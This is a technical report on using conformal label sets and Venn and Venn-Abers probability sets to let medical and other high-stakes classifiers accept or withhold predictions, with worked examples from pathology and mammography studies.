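# Using Venn Prediction Sets to Decide When a High-Stakes Classifier May Act

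## Predictions, prediction sets and the option to abstain

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "cancer" for a tissue sample, or "pay" or "investigate" for a benefits claim. Ordinary classifiers assign every case a class, even when the evidence is weak. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that instead abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Such a model needs an estimate of how reliable each prediction is, and Venn prediction is one way to get it. A Venn predictor groups the new case with similar past cases, counts how those turned out, and returns a small set of probabilities instead of a single one. A hospital or an agency can then let a prediction take effect only if even the smallest of those probabilities is high enough.

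The option to abstain goes back to *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated character recognition as a decision problem and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Venn prediction dates from 2003, when Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov showed in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting* that no algorithm can guarantee probabilities that match observed frequencies if it must output one probability per case. They also showed that an algorithm can give this guarantee, in a precise sense, if it may output several probabilities per case.

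### What an accuracy figure leaves out

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that classifies prostate biopsies as benign or cancerous from scanned slides. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data, the network classified 780 (98%) correctly. It missed 10 of the 354 cancers and labelled 4 of the 440 benign samples as cancerous.

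That is a good result, but it is of limited help to a pathologist reading a single slide. The 98% is an average over the whole batch, so it doesn't separate the 14 wrong readings from the 780 right ones, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Olsson and colleagues also ran the network on 179 biopsies of atypical tissue, such as rare variants of the cancer and benign growths that look like cancer, and it got 44 of them wrong, about a quarter. If one biopsy in twenty at a hospital were of this kind, overall accuracy would fall only to about 97%, but each patient with atypical tissue would have a one-in-four risk of a wrong reading.

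The network also graded the cancers on a five-step scale of severity. Its grade matched the reference pathologist's for 67% of them. The match rate was 85% for the mildest grade and 39% for the middle grade.

Such differences in accuracy can sometimes be detected before the right answer is known. In *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, the paper that introduced the Venn-ADMIT predictor, Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) used a model to label each amino acid in a protein by the local shape of the chain. Overall accuracy on held-out data was 76%. They then sorted the predictions by checking whether each one's nearest neighbours in the training data had the same predicted class and whether the model had labelled those neighbours correctly. Accuracy was 96% for the 24% of amino acids whose 25 nearest neighbours all passed both checks, and 57% for another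 22% whose nearest neighbour failed either check. The sorting doesn't use the true label of the amino acid being classified, so it can also be applied to new cases.

Accuracy is an even poorer guide when one class is rare. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,789 breast cancers in a little over a million Norwegian screening examinations, including cancers found between screening rounds. A program that labelled every examination "normal" would be 99.2% accurate but would find no cancers.

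### Training, calibration and test data

Any claim about the reliability of single predictions depends on labelled cases that the model did not learn from. A model fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its accuracy on them overstates how well it will do on new cases. Olsson and colleagues trained their network on 6,951 biopsies and held out another 837 as a calibration set, which is used to measure how far the predictions can be trusted. The main test set contained 794 biopsies from men who appeared in neither group, and was used only to check the system, not to build it.

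Measurements on the calibration set carry over to new cases only if the two sets are suitably alike. The standard assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, put it more simply: every ordering of the cases is equally probable. If someone shuffled the calibration slides together with next month's slides, no statistical test should be able to tell them apart, except by luck. This assumption is slightly weaker than the more familiar one that all cases are independent draws from one distribution, but it is still easy to violate. For example, the 794 test biopsies came from only 123 men, and samples from the same man presumably resemble each other more than samples from different men.

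A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system meets in use and the data used to calibrate it. In pathology, a new scanner is enough to cause one. Olsson and colleagues trained a version of their system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned on another make. Its error rate exceeded the stated rate at every level they tried.

### Calibrated probabilities

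Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Of the biopsies to which a calibrated system assigns a 0.9 probability of cancer, nine in ten are cancerous, and of those assigned 0.2, two in ten are. Let Y be 1 if a biopsy is cancerous and 0 if not, and let P be the probability the system outputs. Perfect calibration means E(Y | P) = P, so the average of Y over the cases with a given output equals that output. Schmaltz and Rasooly note that the raw scores of a deep neural network are usually not calibrated, even when they look like probabilities and add up to one.

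Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster can get every frequency right while ignoring differences between cases. In the Norwegian data, a system could assign every woman a 0.77% probability of cancer. It would be calibrated but would not help choose whose images need a closer look. A useful system must also distinguish between cases, giving high probabilities to some and low ones to others.

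### Two things called a "prediction set"

A system can express doubt by returning a set instead of a single answer, but the literature uses "prediction set" for two different objects. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, use "Venn prediction set" for a set of probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) uses "prediction set" for a set of possible outcomes and calls the set of probabilities a calibrated confidence interval. To avoid confusion, this report uses "label set" for a set of possible classes and "probability set" for a set of possible probabilities for a class.

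Conformal prediction checks each possible class against the calibration cases and returns a label set at a confidence level the user chooses beforehand. For a biopsy that the network calls cancer, the set might be {cancer} at 95% and {benign, cancer} at 99.9%, because a higher confidence level makes it harder to rule a class out. A one-label set, which contains exactly one class, can be treated as a definite prediction, but a set with both classes cannot, because everyone already knew the biopsy was one or the other.

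A Venn predictor returns two probabilities of cancer for the same biopsy. If the calibration set holds 199 similar biopsies, of which 194 proved to be cancer, the predictor adds the new biopsy to them, once as benign and once as cancer, and computes 194/200 and 195/200. The probability set is {0.970, 0.975}. The lower Venn probability is the smallest probability in the set for the predicted class, here 0.970.

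Label sets and probability sets also have different guarantees. The guarantee for label sets concerns coverage, the share of cases whose true class lies in the label set. At a 95% confidence level, and given exchangeability, that share is at least 95% on average over all cases. The guarantee for probability sets concerns calibration. One member of the set is a calibrated probability, though nobody can tell which until the true class is known. Size also has a different meaning, because a label set grows when the system cannot distinguish between classes, while a probability set grows when there are few similar past cases to count. With only 9 such cases, all cancer, the probability set would be {0.9, 1}. With 99, of which 60 were cancer, it would be {0.60, 0.61}. This second estimate is tight, but a probability of about 0.6 is a very poor reason to tell a patient that he has cancer.

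### Accepting, rejecting and counting

A selective classifier maps each case either to one class or to a rejection. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe it as a predictor h, which proposes a class for the case x, and a rejector r, which scores how far to trust the proposal. The classifier outputs h(x) if r(x) is at least a threshold t, and "reject" otherwise. An accepted prediction takes effect, while a rejected one is withheld, which is also called abstaining. The score can be the network's highest class probability or a lower Venn probability. The scheme also covers label sets if sets with one label are accepted and all others are rejected.

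Two numbers describe the result, and neither means much alone. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases whose prediction the system accepts. Accuracy among accepted is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Olsson and colleagues report the counts for both kinds of tissue, using label sets at a 99.9% confidence level for the ordinary biopsies. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 biopsies of each kind and assume that the system accepted every biopsy it did not flag.

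| Biopsies and rule | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, accept all | 1,000 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 98.2% |
| Ordinary, accept one-label sets | 780 | 1 | 220 | 78% | 99.8% |
| Atypical, accept all | 1,000 | 246 | 0 | 100% | 75.4% |
| Atypical, accept one-label sets | 201 | 17 | 799 | 20% | 91.7% |
| Either kind, reject all | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | undefined |

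On ordinary tissue the tradeoff looks excellent, because sending a little over a fifth of the slides to a human removes nearly all the errors. On atypical tissue, Olsson and colleagues report an error rate of 2%, which is 3 errors in 179 biopsies. But the system flagged 143 of those biopsies for review, so the 3 errors fell among the 36 predictions it accepted, a rate of about 8%. Both rates are correct, but the 8% is the risk faced by someone who acts on an accepted prediction, though with only 36 cases the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

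The last row shows the degenerate case, a system that rejects everything. It makes no errors, so it satisfies any limit on errors, but it does no useful work. Similarly, a system that always returns the label set {benign, cancer} has perfect coverage but doesn't help distinguish the two. Schmaltz and Rasooly rule this out by asking for as many one-label sets as possible, subject to the accuracy requirement. An accuracy requirement therefore needs to be paired with an acceptance rate. *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification*, a study of lung scans, reports both. In its simulated workflow, the system accepted 38.8% of cases without review, all of them classified as benign, and was right on 96.7% of those. At these rates, it would accept 388 of 1,000 nodules and misclassify about 13 of those 388.

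Even the pair can hide a difference between the classes when it pools them. The system that Hovda and colleagues studied labels each mammogram negative, positive or "unclassified", and leaves the unclassified ones to the radiologists. At one setting it marked 70% of the examinations negative and 3% positive. About one in 970 of the negatives was a cancer, and only about 17% of the positives were. A positive label may still justify a second look, but nobody should treat it as a diagnosis.

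### Estimating, withholding and what comes next

There are three separate steps between a doubtful prediction and a decision about a patient: estimating how reliable the prediction is, accepting or withholding it, and deciding what happens to the case if it is withheld. A Venn predictor performs only the first step. It returns {0.970, 0.975} whether the hospital requires 0.95 or 0.99, and the hospital chooses which to require. If the prediction is withheld, the patient still needs an answer from a person, a further test or a stronger model, and sending the case on in this way is called escalation.

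Each step can fail while the others work. A new scanner can make the estimate unreliable, and a lax threshold can let the classifier act on cases that a good estimate marks as uncertain. Escalation can fail if the reviewer is no better than the classifier. Olsson and colleagues calculated that combining the network with human review of the flagged slides would slightly improve the ability to distinguish cancer from benign tissue, assuming that the reviewers performed as well as expert prostate pathologists. That assumption may be fair at a large teaching hospital, but whether it holds does not depend on the quality of the label sets.

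Combining the steps also loses information. The lung-nodule system used one "priority referral" category both for cases it confidently called malignant and for cases about which it was highly uncertain. A radiologist who opens such a case needs to know which it is. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also separate ambiguity rejection, where the case lies between classes, from novelty rejection, where the training data held little or nothing like it. With two classes, a label set containing both indicates ambiguity, and an empty set indicates novelty. An ambiguous slide may need another stain or a second opinion, while a run of novel slides may mean that someone has changed the scanner.

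When a classifier does not abstain, a person can still make the final decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system in routine use in Germany. Among the examinations read with its help, the system tagged 154,891 as normal. A consensus group further evaluated 8,032 of these despite the tag, and 20 of the women were found to have breast cancer.

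## Why a one-label conformal set can be wrong more often than its stated error rate

A conformal predictor's 90% confidence level is an average over all the label sets it produces, and the one-label sets among them can be wrong much more often than one time in ten. A doctor who sees the label set {cancer} at that level will probably take it to mean that the patient has cancer with at least 90% probability, and some systems build that reading into their rules. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which sorts cases into "violation" and "no violation", a one-label set means "Proceed" and a two-label set means "Review".

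### Building a label set

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The developer trains a model and uses it to define a score s(x, y), which is high when class y fits case x badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for class y. The developer then computes the score of every calibration case, using its true class.

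When a new case arrives, the system tries each possible class in turn and compares the resulting score with the calibration scores. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, express the comparison as a p-value. With n calibration cases, it is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration cases with a score of at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

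A small p-value means few calibration cases fit their true class as badly as the new case fits y. The label set contains every class whose p-value exceeds the error level α, which is 0.10 for 90% confidence.

A network gives a new biopsy a 0.7 probability of cancer, and there are 99 calibration biopsies to compare it with. The new biopsy's score is 0.3 for "cancer" and 0.7 for "benign". If 30 calibration biopsies score 0.3 or more, and 4 of them score 0.7 or more, the p-values are 31/100 for "cancer" and 5/100 for "benign". The label set is {cancer} at α = 0.10 and contains both labels at α = 0.01.

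The coverage theorem follows from a fact about ranks. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new case's true-class score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ordering. The probability that the true class gets a p-value of α or less is therefore at most α, so

P(true class is in the label set) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of calibration cases. Statisticians call it marginal coverage because the probability averages over all new cases and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A hospital that calibrates once has only one of those sets, and its miss rate with that set may be higher than the stated rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a standard correction. With 500 calibration cases, a hospital that wants to be 95% sure of a miss rate below 10% has to run the predictor at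 α = 0.045.

### Where the misses fall

Suppose a system produces label sets for 1,000 biopsies at 90% coverage, and 100 of the sets miss the true class. It returns both classes for 600 biopsies and a single class for the other 400. A set with both classes always contains the true one, so all 100 misses are among the 400 one-label sets. Those sets are therefore wrong 25% of the time, although the stated error rate is 10%.

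The mix of sets varies across the table, but the total stays at 100 misses in 1,000 cases. An empty set always counts as a miss.

| One-label sets | Two-label sets | Empty sets | Misses among one-label sets | Accuracy of one-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 75% |
| 400 | 550 | 50 | 50 | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 940 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 95.7% |

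A model that had learned nothing could produce the first row. If the two classes are equally common, it can pick 200 biopsies at random, guess a class for each, and return both classes for the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, but coverage is 90%, so the theorem holds. In the last row, the model is so accurate that its one-label sets account for fewer than the 100 allowed misses, and empty sets account for the rest. The one-label sets are then wrong less often than the stated error rate.

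Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a formula for two classes. The error rate of the one-label sets is (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets). They derive it for a version of conformal prediction that misses at a rate of exactly α. They also note that earlier papers on one-label sets used several formulas, none of them quite right for its setting. With three or more classes, a two-label set can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit instead of the exact rate.

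The gap is therefore small on easy tasks and large on hard ones. In the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues, 78% of the ordinary biopsies got a one-label set at the 99.9% level, so the formula caps the error rate of those sets at 0.1% / 0.78, or about 0.13%. *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency* (2021) reports that, across a range of standard datasets, the share of one-label sets that were correct ranged from 98% on iris flowers to 50% on wines and tended to follow the accuracy of the underlying classifier. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset on which more than 30% of the {active} sets, the ones a chemist would act on, were wrong at α = 0.01. With an overall miss rate of 1%, this is possible only if {active} sets make up about 3% of the total or less, which is plausible when active compounds are rare.

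The formula also implies that if coverage stays the same and no sets are empty, producing more one-label sets lowers their error rate, because the same number of misses is spread over more sets. Raising their share from 40% to 60%, for example, lowers the error rate from 25% to about 17%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to produce more one-label sets. The score still guarantees only marginal coverage, and a weak classifier limits how far the share can rise.

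How a system handles empty sets also affects how often its one-label sets are wrong. The "Proceed or Review" system adds the more probable class whenever a set would otherwise be empty. It includes "violation" if the estimated probability of a violation is high enough and "no violation" if that probability is low enough, so a set would be empty only when the probability falls between the two cut-offs. Adding a class therefore gives these middle cases a one-label set, and so a "Proceed". An empty set can be read as a sign of novelty when the score measures distance from known cases, but when the score is computed from class probabilities, it can simply mean that neither class was clearly more probable.

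### Coverage for each input

No method can achieve useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution, a result that *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) credits to Lei and Wasserman (2014) and Barber and colleagues (2021). A 95% guarantee for each slide would solve the problem, because it would also hold for any group of slides chosen by their appearance, including the group with one-label sets. The paper describes a case where this would be feasible. If there were only a few possible inputs and the calibration set contained many copies of each, the developer could set a separate cut-off for each input. Real inputs such as images have far too many possible values for this approach.

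Suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage for every possible slide, whatever the distribution. The calibration set almost certainly contains no exact copy of the new slide, so the calibration data would look the same whether slides exactly like it were cancerous or benign. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the label set must include "cancer" at least 95% of the time and "benign" at least 95% of the time. It must therefore include both at least 90% of the time, even for slides that are easy for the network to classify. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls such sets "degenerate".

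Schmaltz and Rasooly conclude that a guarantee for one-label sets would be stronger than marginal coverage, and that ordinary conformal predictors don't provide it. They also measured the shortfall on protein, sentiment and grammar data. But the impossibility result doesn't rule out a guarantee for one-label sets as a group, because a group can be large enough to check against calibration data.

### Conditioning on a category or on the true class

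Mondrian conformal prediction sorts cases into categories and computes each p-value from the calibration cases in the new case's own category. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within every category, provided that cases are exchangeable within it. If a hospital can recognise atypical tissue beforehand, it can make that a category. High coverage on ordinary slides then can't make up for poor coverage on atypical ones, and the guarantee still holds if the proportion of atypical tissue changes.

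Within a category, though, errors are still concentrated in the one-label sets. If 60% of the atypical slides get two-label sets at 90% coverage and none get empty sets, the one-label sets for atypical tissue are 75% accurate. Small categories also limit the method's ability to exclude classes. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases in the category, so a category needs at least 19 cases before the method can exclude any class at α = 0.05, and at least 999 at α = 0.001.

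Label-conditional conformal prediction uses the true class as the category. To decide whether to include "cancer" in a label set, it compares the new case only with calibration cases of cancer. This protects a rare class. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, a system with 95% marginal coverage could leave "cancer" out of the label set of every woman who has it, because that adds only 1 percentage point to the overall miss rate. Label-conditional coverage at 95% requires the label sets of at least 95% of those women to include "cancer".

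A radiologist sees the label in the set but not the true class, so she needs to know how often that label is right. Suppose a system screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and returns one label for each woman with exactly 95% coverage in each class. It labels 95 of the women with cancer {cancer}, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 healthy women. Only 16% of these 590 {cancer} sets are right, even though coverage is 95% in both classes. Of the 9,410 {normal} sets, only 5 are wrong. Label-conditional coverage helps prevent a system from ignoring the rare class, but it doesn't measure how often an accepted label is right.

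Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also point out that their formula is limited because it needs the share of empty sets, and nobody can count empty sets by true class when the true classes are unknown. The count is easy for categories known beforehand, such as age or sex.

### Estimating the error and controlling the false coverage rate

Conformal researchers have several answers to the one-label problem, and they differ in what they control. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use their formula to estimate the error rate of the accepted one-label sets. For a batch of n new cases with e empty sets and s one-label sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. It needs no true labels for the new cases, because conformal theory already fixes the expected number of misses. A hospital can compute the estimate at many values of α, plot it against the rejection rate and choose a point on the curve. (If the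 hospital has lowered α to allow for an unlucky calibration set, a cautious bound needs the original miss rate in place of α. The published bound uses the lowered one, which the derivation doesn't support.)

The drawback is that the system may have to reject many cases. On a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, a nearest-neighbour method gave one-label sets to at most about 40% of the cases, whatever the choice of α, so the system had to reject at least about 60%. The estimate also fails if the new cases aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases, because the total number of misses is then unknown.

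Gazin and colleagues control the false coverage rate instead of just estimating it. This rate is the expected share of reported label sets that miss the true label. The user first decides which sets count as informative, such as those with one label when there are two classes. For each case, their procedure, InfoSP, finds the smallest error level at which the set becomes informative. It then finds the largest k for which at least k of the m cases have informative sets at the stricter level αk/m, and reports those cases' sets at that level.

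With 1,000 biopsies and α = 0.10, InfoSP can report 200 sets only if at least 200 biopsies have one-label sets at α = 0.02. At that level, at most 20 misses are expected among all 1,000 biopsies, so even if every miss falls on the 200 reported sets, misses make up at most 10% of them. (The full proof must also account for the fact that k, the number of reported sets, depends on the data.) The stricter level leaves fewer one-label sets, and the loss is worst when informative sets are rare, since k/m, the fraction of cases reported, is then very small. A second procedure, InfoSCOP, first uses half of the calibration data to remove unpromising cases. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, object that it is unclear how to tune this step.

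Solomon and colleagues start from the model's estimated class probabilities and tighten the acceptance rule until it makes few enough errors on the calibration data. One version chooses the first rule for which (1 + misses among accepted calibration cases) / (1 + accepted calibration cases) is at most α. If the rule accepts 400 calibration cases and α is 0.10, at most 39 of them may be misses. In their experiments, this accepted substantially more useful cases than the alternatives.

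The procedure has a weakness when the model is overconfident. With two classes and one-label sets, its rule amounts to a cut-off on the higher class probability, and this cut-off never rises above 1 − α. At α = 0.10, the procedure must accept every case that the model rates at 0.90 or more. If the model is wrong on a fifth of those cases, the procedure can't raise the cut-off to 0.97, and it may report nothing. That is safe, but a hospital then loses the predictions above 0.97 that it could have used.

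A false coverage rate is also less useful when patients arrive one at a time. Jin and Ren show that for a single case it equals the probability that the system both selects the case and misses its class. In the example with 1,000 biopsies, that probability is 100/1,000, so the ordinary one-label sets already meet a 10% limit even though a quarter of them are wrong. Solomon and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee of this kind for cases that arrive singly, but they show control of misses divided by selected cases, the ratio that matters here, only for large samples and under further assumptions.

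### Coverage conditional on selection

Jin and Ren require that, once the system has selected a case, its label set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee this because selection breaks exchangeability. The new case has passed a filter that many calibration cases would not have passed.

The method makes the calibration cases comparable to the selected case again by using only those that would have passed the same filter. It first builds ordinary label sets and selects cases by a rule, such as keeping those with one label. For each selected case and each candidate class, it swaps the case with every calibration case in turn and reruns the selection. The calibration cases that would have been selected in the new case's place form a reference set, and the method builds a new label set from their scores alone. For a single new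 case and a symmetric selection rule, this is the same as Mondrian prediction with "selected" as the category.

However, the fresh set may contain more than one label. For example, a biopsy selected because its first set was {cancer} may then get {benign, cancer}. In the 75% example, coverage of 90% on the 400 selected biopsies allows only 40 misses, so at least 60 of the 100 wrong sets must gain a second label. The method can't identify the wrong sets beforehand, so it will usually widen some correct ones as well. If it widens 60 wrong sets and 140 correct ones, 200 one-label sets remain, and they include all 40 misses, an error rate of 20%. Jin and Ren's guarantee holds across all 400 fresh sets, but a hospital that acts only on those that still have one label may again be wrong more often than the stated 10%.

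*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids the widening by fixing the size of the set first. A user can require one label per case, and the method then estimates the coverage of the resulting sets. However, the user no longer chooses the error level.

### Controlling a loss instead of a miss rate

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that conformal risk control replaces the miss rate with any bounded loss that changes in one direction as a tuning parameter changes. Some errors are worse than others, so a hospital could count a missed cancer as 1 and a false alarm as 0.2. Given exchangeability, the method keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit. Risk-controlling prediction sets give a stronger guarantee: with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the average loss on new cases stays below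 the limit. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious cut-off and larger sets.

Neither guarantee limits the error rate among one-label sets if the loss is averaged over all cases. With a loss of 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, both methods control ordinary coverage, and the 400 one-label sets can still be just 75% accurate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) averages the loss over accepted cases only. The user sets the share of cases to accept and the risk allowed among them, and the method looks for the smallest label sets that satisfy both. This controls the right quantity, but an accepted set may again contain several labels.

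Any such limit also requires enough calibration cases of the relevant kind. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of skin images, found no errors in 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but 42 cases were too few to certify an error rate below 5% once the study corrected for testing several claims. Even without the correction, a system with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors in 42 cases about 12% of the time.

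Another approach keeps the conformal set but adds a second check on each one-label set. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this for a three-class diagnosis of Parkinson-like disorders. A separate model estimates the probability that the most likely label is wrong. The system keeps a one-label set only if this estimate is low enough, and otherwise adds labels. Adding labels can't reduce coverage, so the conformal guarantee still holds. The reliability of the remaining one-label sets depends on how well the estimated probabilities match observed frequencies, and conformal coverage doesn't guarantee that match.

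## How a Venn predictor turns similar past cases into a set of probabilities

Venn prediction aims at that match directly, and its calibration guarantee holds whether the underlying model is good or bad.

### Counting with each possible label

The developer first chooses a taxonomy, the rule that sorts cases into categories. A simple taxonomy groups biopsies for which the network predicts the same class with scores in the same band, such as 0.9 to 1. The predictor adds a new biopsy once as benign and once as cancer, and each time computes the share of cancers in the new biopsy's category.

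Suppose the new biopsy falls into a category with 99 past ones, all of which the network called cancer, and the network was right about 93 of them. With the new biopsy labelled benign, the share of cancers is 93/100. With the new biopsy labelled cancer, it is 94/100. The probability set is {0.93, 0.94}, and the lower Venn probability is 0.93. In general, with cancer coded as 1 and benign as 0, the probability for the trial label y is

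p(y) = (cases labelled 1 in the new case's category) / (all cases in that category),

where both counts include the new case with label y.

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, allow almost any taxonomy, even one that uses the labels, including the trial label of the new case. The one substantive condition is that the grouping must not depend on the order of the cases, so the taxonomy can't treat the new case differently from the old ones. "The new biopsy and its 25 nearest neighbours in the calibration set" is not a valid category, because each neighbour has different neighbours of its own. A taxonomy can use neighbours if it compares every case with a separate set of training examples, as the Venn-ADMIT predictor does.

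The taxonomy doesn't affect the guarantee, but it largely determines whether the output is useful. If all cases share one category, every patient gets the overall cancer rate. If each case has its own category, the predictor computes 0/1 and 1/1 and returns {0, 1} for everyone. Useful taxonomies have categories narrow enough to distinguish patients but large enough to give stable counts.

### The validity theorem

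Vovk and Petej assume that the past cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. Let Y be the new case's true label, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities computed with the trial labels 0 and 1. Their theorem states that there is a selector S, a random variable equal to 0 or 1, such that P_S is perfectly calibrated:

E(Y | P_S) = P_S with probability one.

The selector in their proof is the true label, S = Y. The calibrated probability is therefore P₁ if the biopsy is cancerous and P₀ if it is benign, so nobody can tell which one it is before the diagnosis is known. Van der Laan and Alaa prove the result under the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

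The proof relies on symmetry within the category. Suppose 94 of the 100 biopsies in the category, including the new one, turn out to be cancer. If the cases are exchangeable, the new biopsy is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability that it is cancer is 94/100. If it is cancer, the other 99 biopsies include 93 cancers, and the predictor returned {0.93, 0.94}. If it is benign, the other 99 include 94 cancers, and the predictor returned {0.94, 0.95}. In both cases, the number computed with the true label is 0.94, which equals the probability of cancer. When several categories have the same share of cancers, averaging over them leaves that share unchanged.

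A corollary that is easier to check in practice is that the frequency of cancer across all new cases must lie between the average of the smaller probabilities and the average of the larger ones. Vovk and Petej also prove a converse: any method that ignores the order of the past cases and is perfectly calibrated in this sense must include among its outputs the two probabilities from some Venn predictor.

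The theorem is weak when the two probabilities are far apart. A predictor that returns {0, 1} for every patient satisfies it, because the probability corresponding to the true label then equals that label. Vovk and Petej therefore call a prediction useful only when the two probabilities are close.

### Why the set is not a confidence interval

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval between the two probabilities contains the true probability, whichever "true probability" is meant. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) nevertheless describes the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability under standard I.I.D. assumptions", meaning that the cases are independent and come from one distribution. That description is of Venn-Abers prediction, a variant described below, but its guarantee is the same theorem.

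It could mean the share of cancers among all biopsies in the category, past and future, of which the 99 past biopsies are only a sample. With fixed categories and two labels, the width of the set is always 1/(n + 1) for n past cases, because the set reflects only the effect of one extra label. Sampling error shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The table shows the difference for a category in which the true share of cancers is 14 in 15, or 93.3%.

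| Past cases in the category | Width of the set | Standard error of the observed share | Chance that the true share lies between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 54% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 16% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 5% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 1.6% |

With more data, the Venn set gets closer to the true share but becomes less likely to contain that share. For 93 cancers in 99 biopsies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.97, which is about ten times as wide as the Venn set {0.93, 0.94}. A hospital that requires a probability of at least 0.90 would accept this biopsy because its lower Venn probability is 0.93, although the true share of cancers among such biopsies could plausibly be 0.88.

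The "true probability" could also mean the probability for this particular biopsy, given everything visible on its slide. Suppose a good enough observer could always make the correct diagnosis from the slide. Each biopsy's probability is then 0 or 1, so {0.93, 0.94} never contains it, yet the theorem still holds. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) cites a result from Angelopoulos and colleagues that explains why no method can easily do better. When every exact input has probability zero, as with detailed images, covering the probability for a given input is as hard as predicting the label. Each slide appears only once in the data, so the data look the same whether every slide has a 93% chance of being cancer or 93% of slides are certain to be cancer and the rest are certain not to be.

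The width of the set measures only how much the label of one more case could change the estimate. A wide set is a good reason for caution, but the estimate can be inaccurate even when the set is narrow. To allow for sampling error, a hospital has to compute a confidence interval from the same counts. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the cases that pass a threshold, because it conditions on the probability computed with the true label, which isn't available to the system.

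### Letting the data choose the categories

With fixed score bands, the developer has to decide how many bands to use. Venn-Abers prediction instead draws the bands from the calibration data using isotonic regression. This method converts scores into probabilities with only one restriction, that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among all the functions that meet this restriction, it picks the one that makes the observed labels most likely. The name "Abers" combines the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who published the regression technique in 1955.

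The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and puts those with the same score in one block, whose probability is the share of its cases that are cancers. Whenever a block has a higher probability than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the share. It stops when the probabilities no longer fall as the score rises.

A Venn-Abers predictor fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and returns the probability that each fit assigns to the new case. The table shows this calculation for ten calibration biopsies and a new biopsy with a score of 0.65.

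| Score | True class | Fit without the new biopsy | Fit with it as benign | Fit with it as cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | cancer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | cancer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | cancer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 (new) | unknown | – | **0.60** | **0.80** |
| 0.70 | cancer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
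| 0.80 | benign | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | cancer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | cancer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The benign biopsy at 0.80 scored higher than three cancers, so the algorithm pools those four cases into one block. The new biopsy joins them, which makes its probability of cancer 3/5 if it is counted as benign and 4/5 if it is counted as cancer. A Venn predictor would give the same probabilities for a category with four past cases, three of them cancer. Since every block's probability is the share of cancers in it, the blocks serve as categories, and Vovk and Petej's theorem applies.

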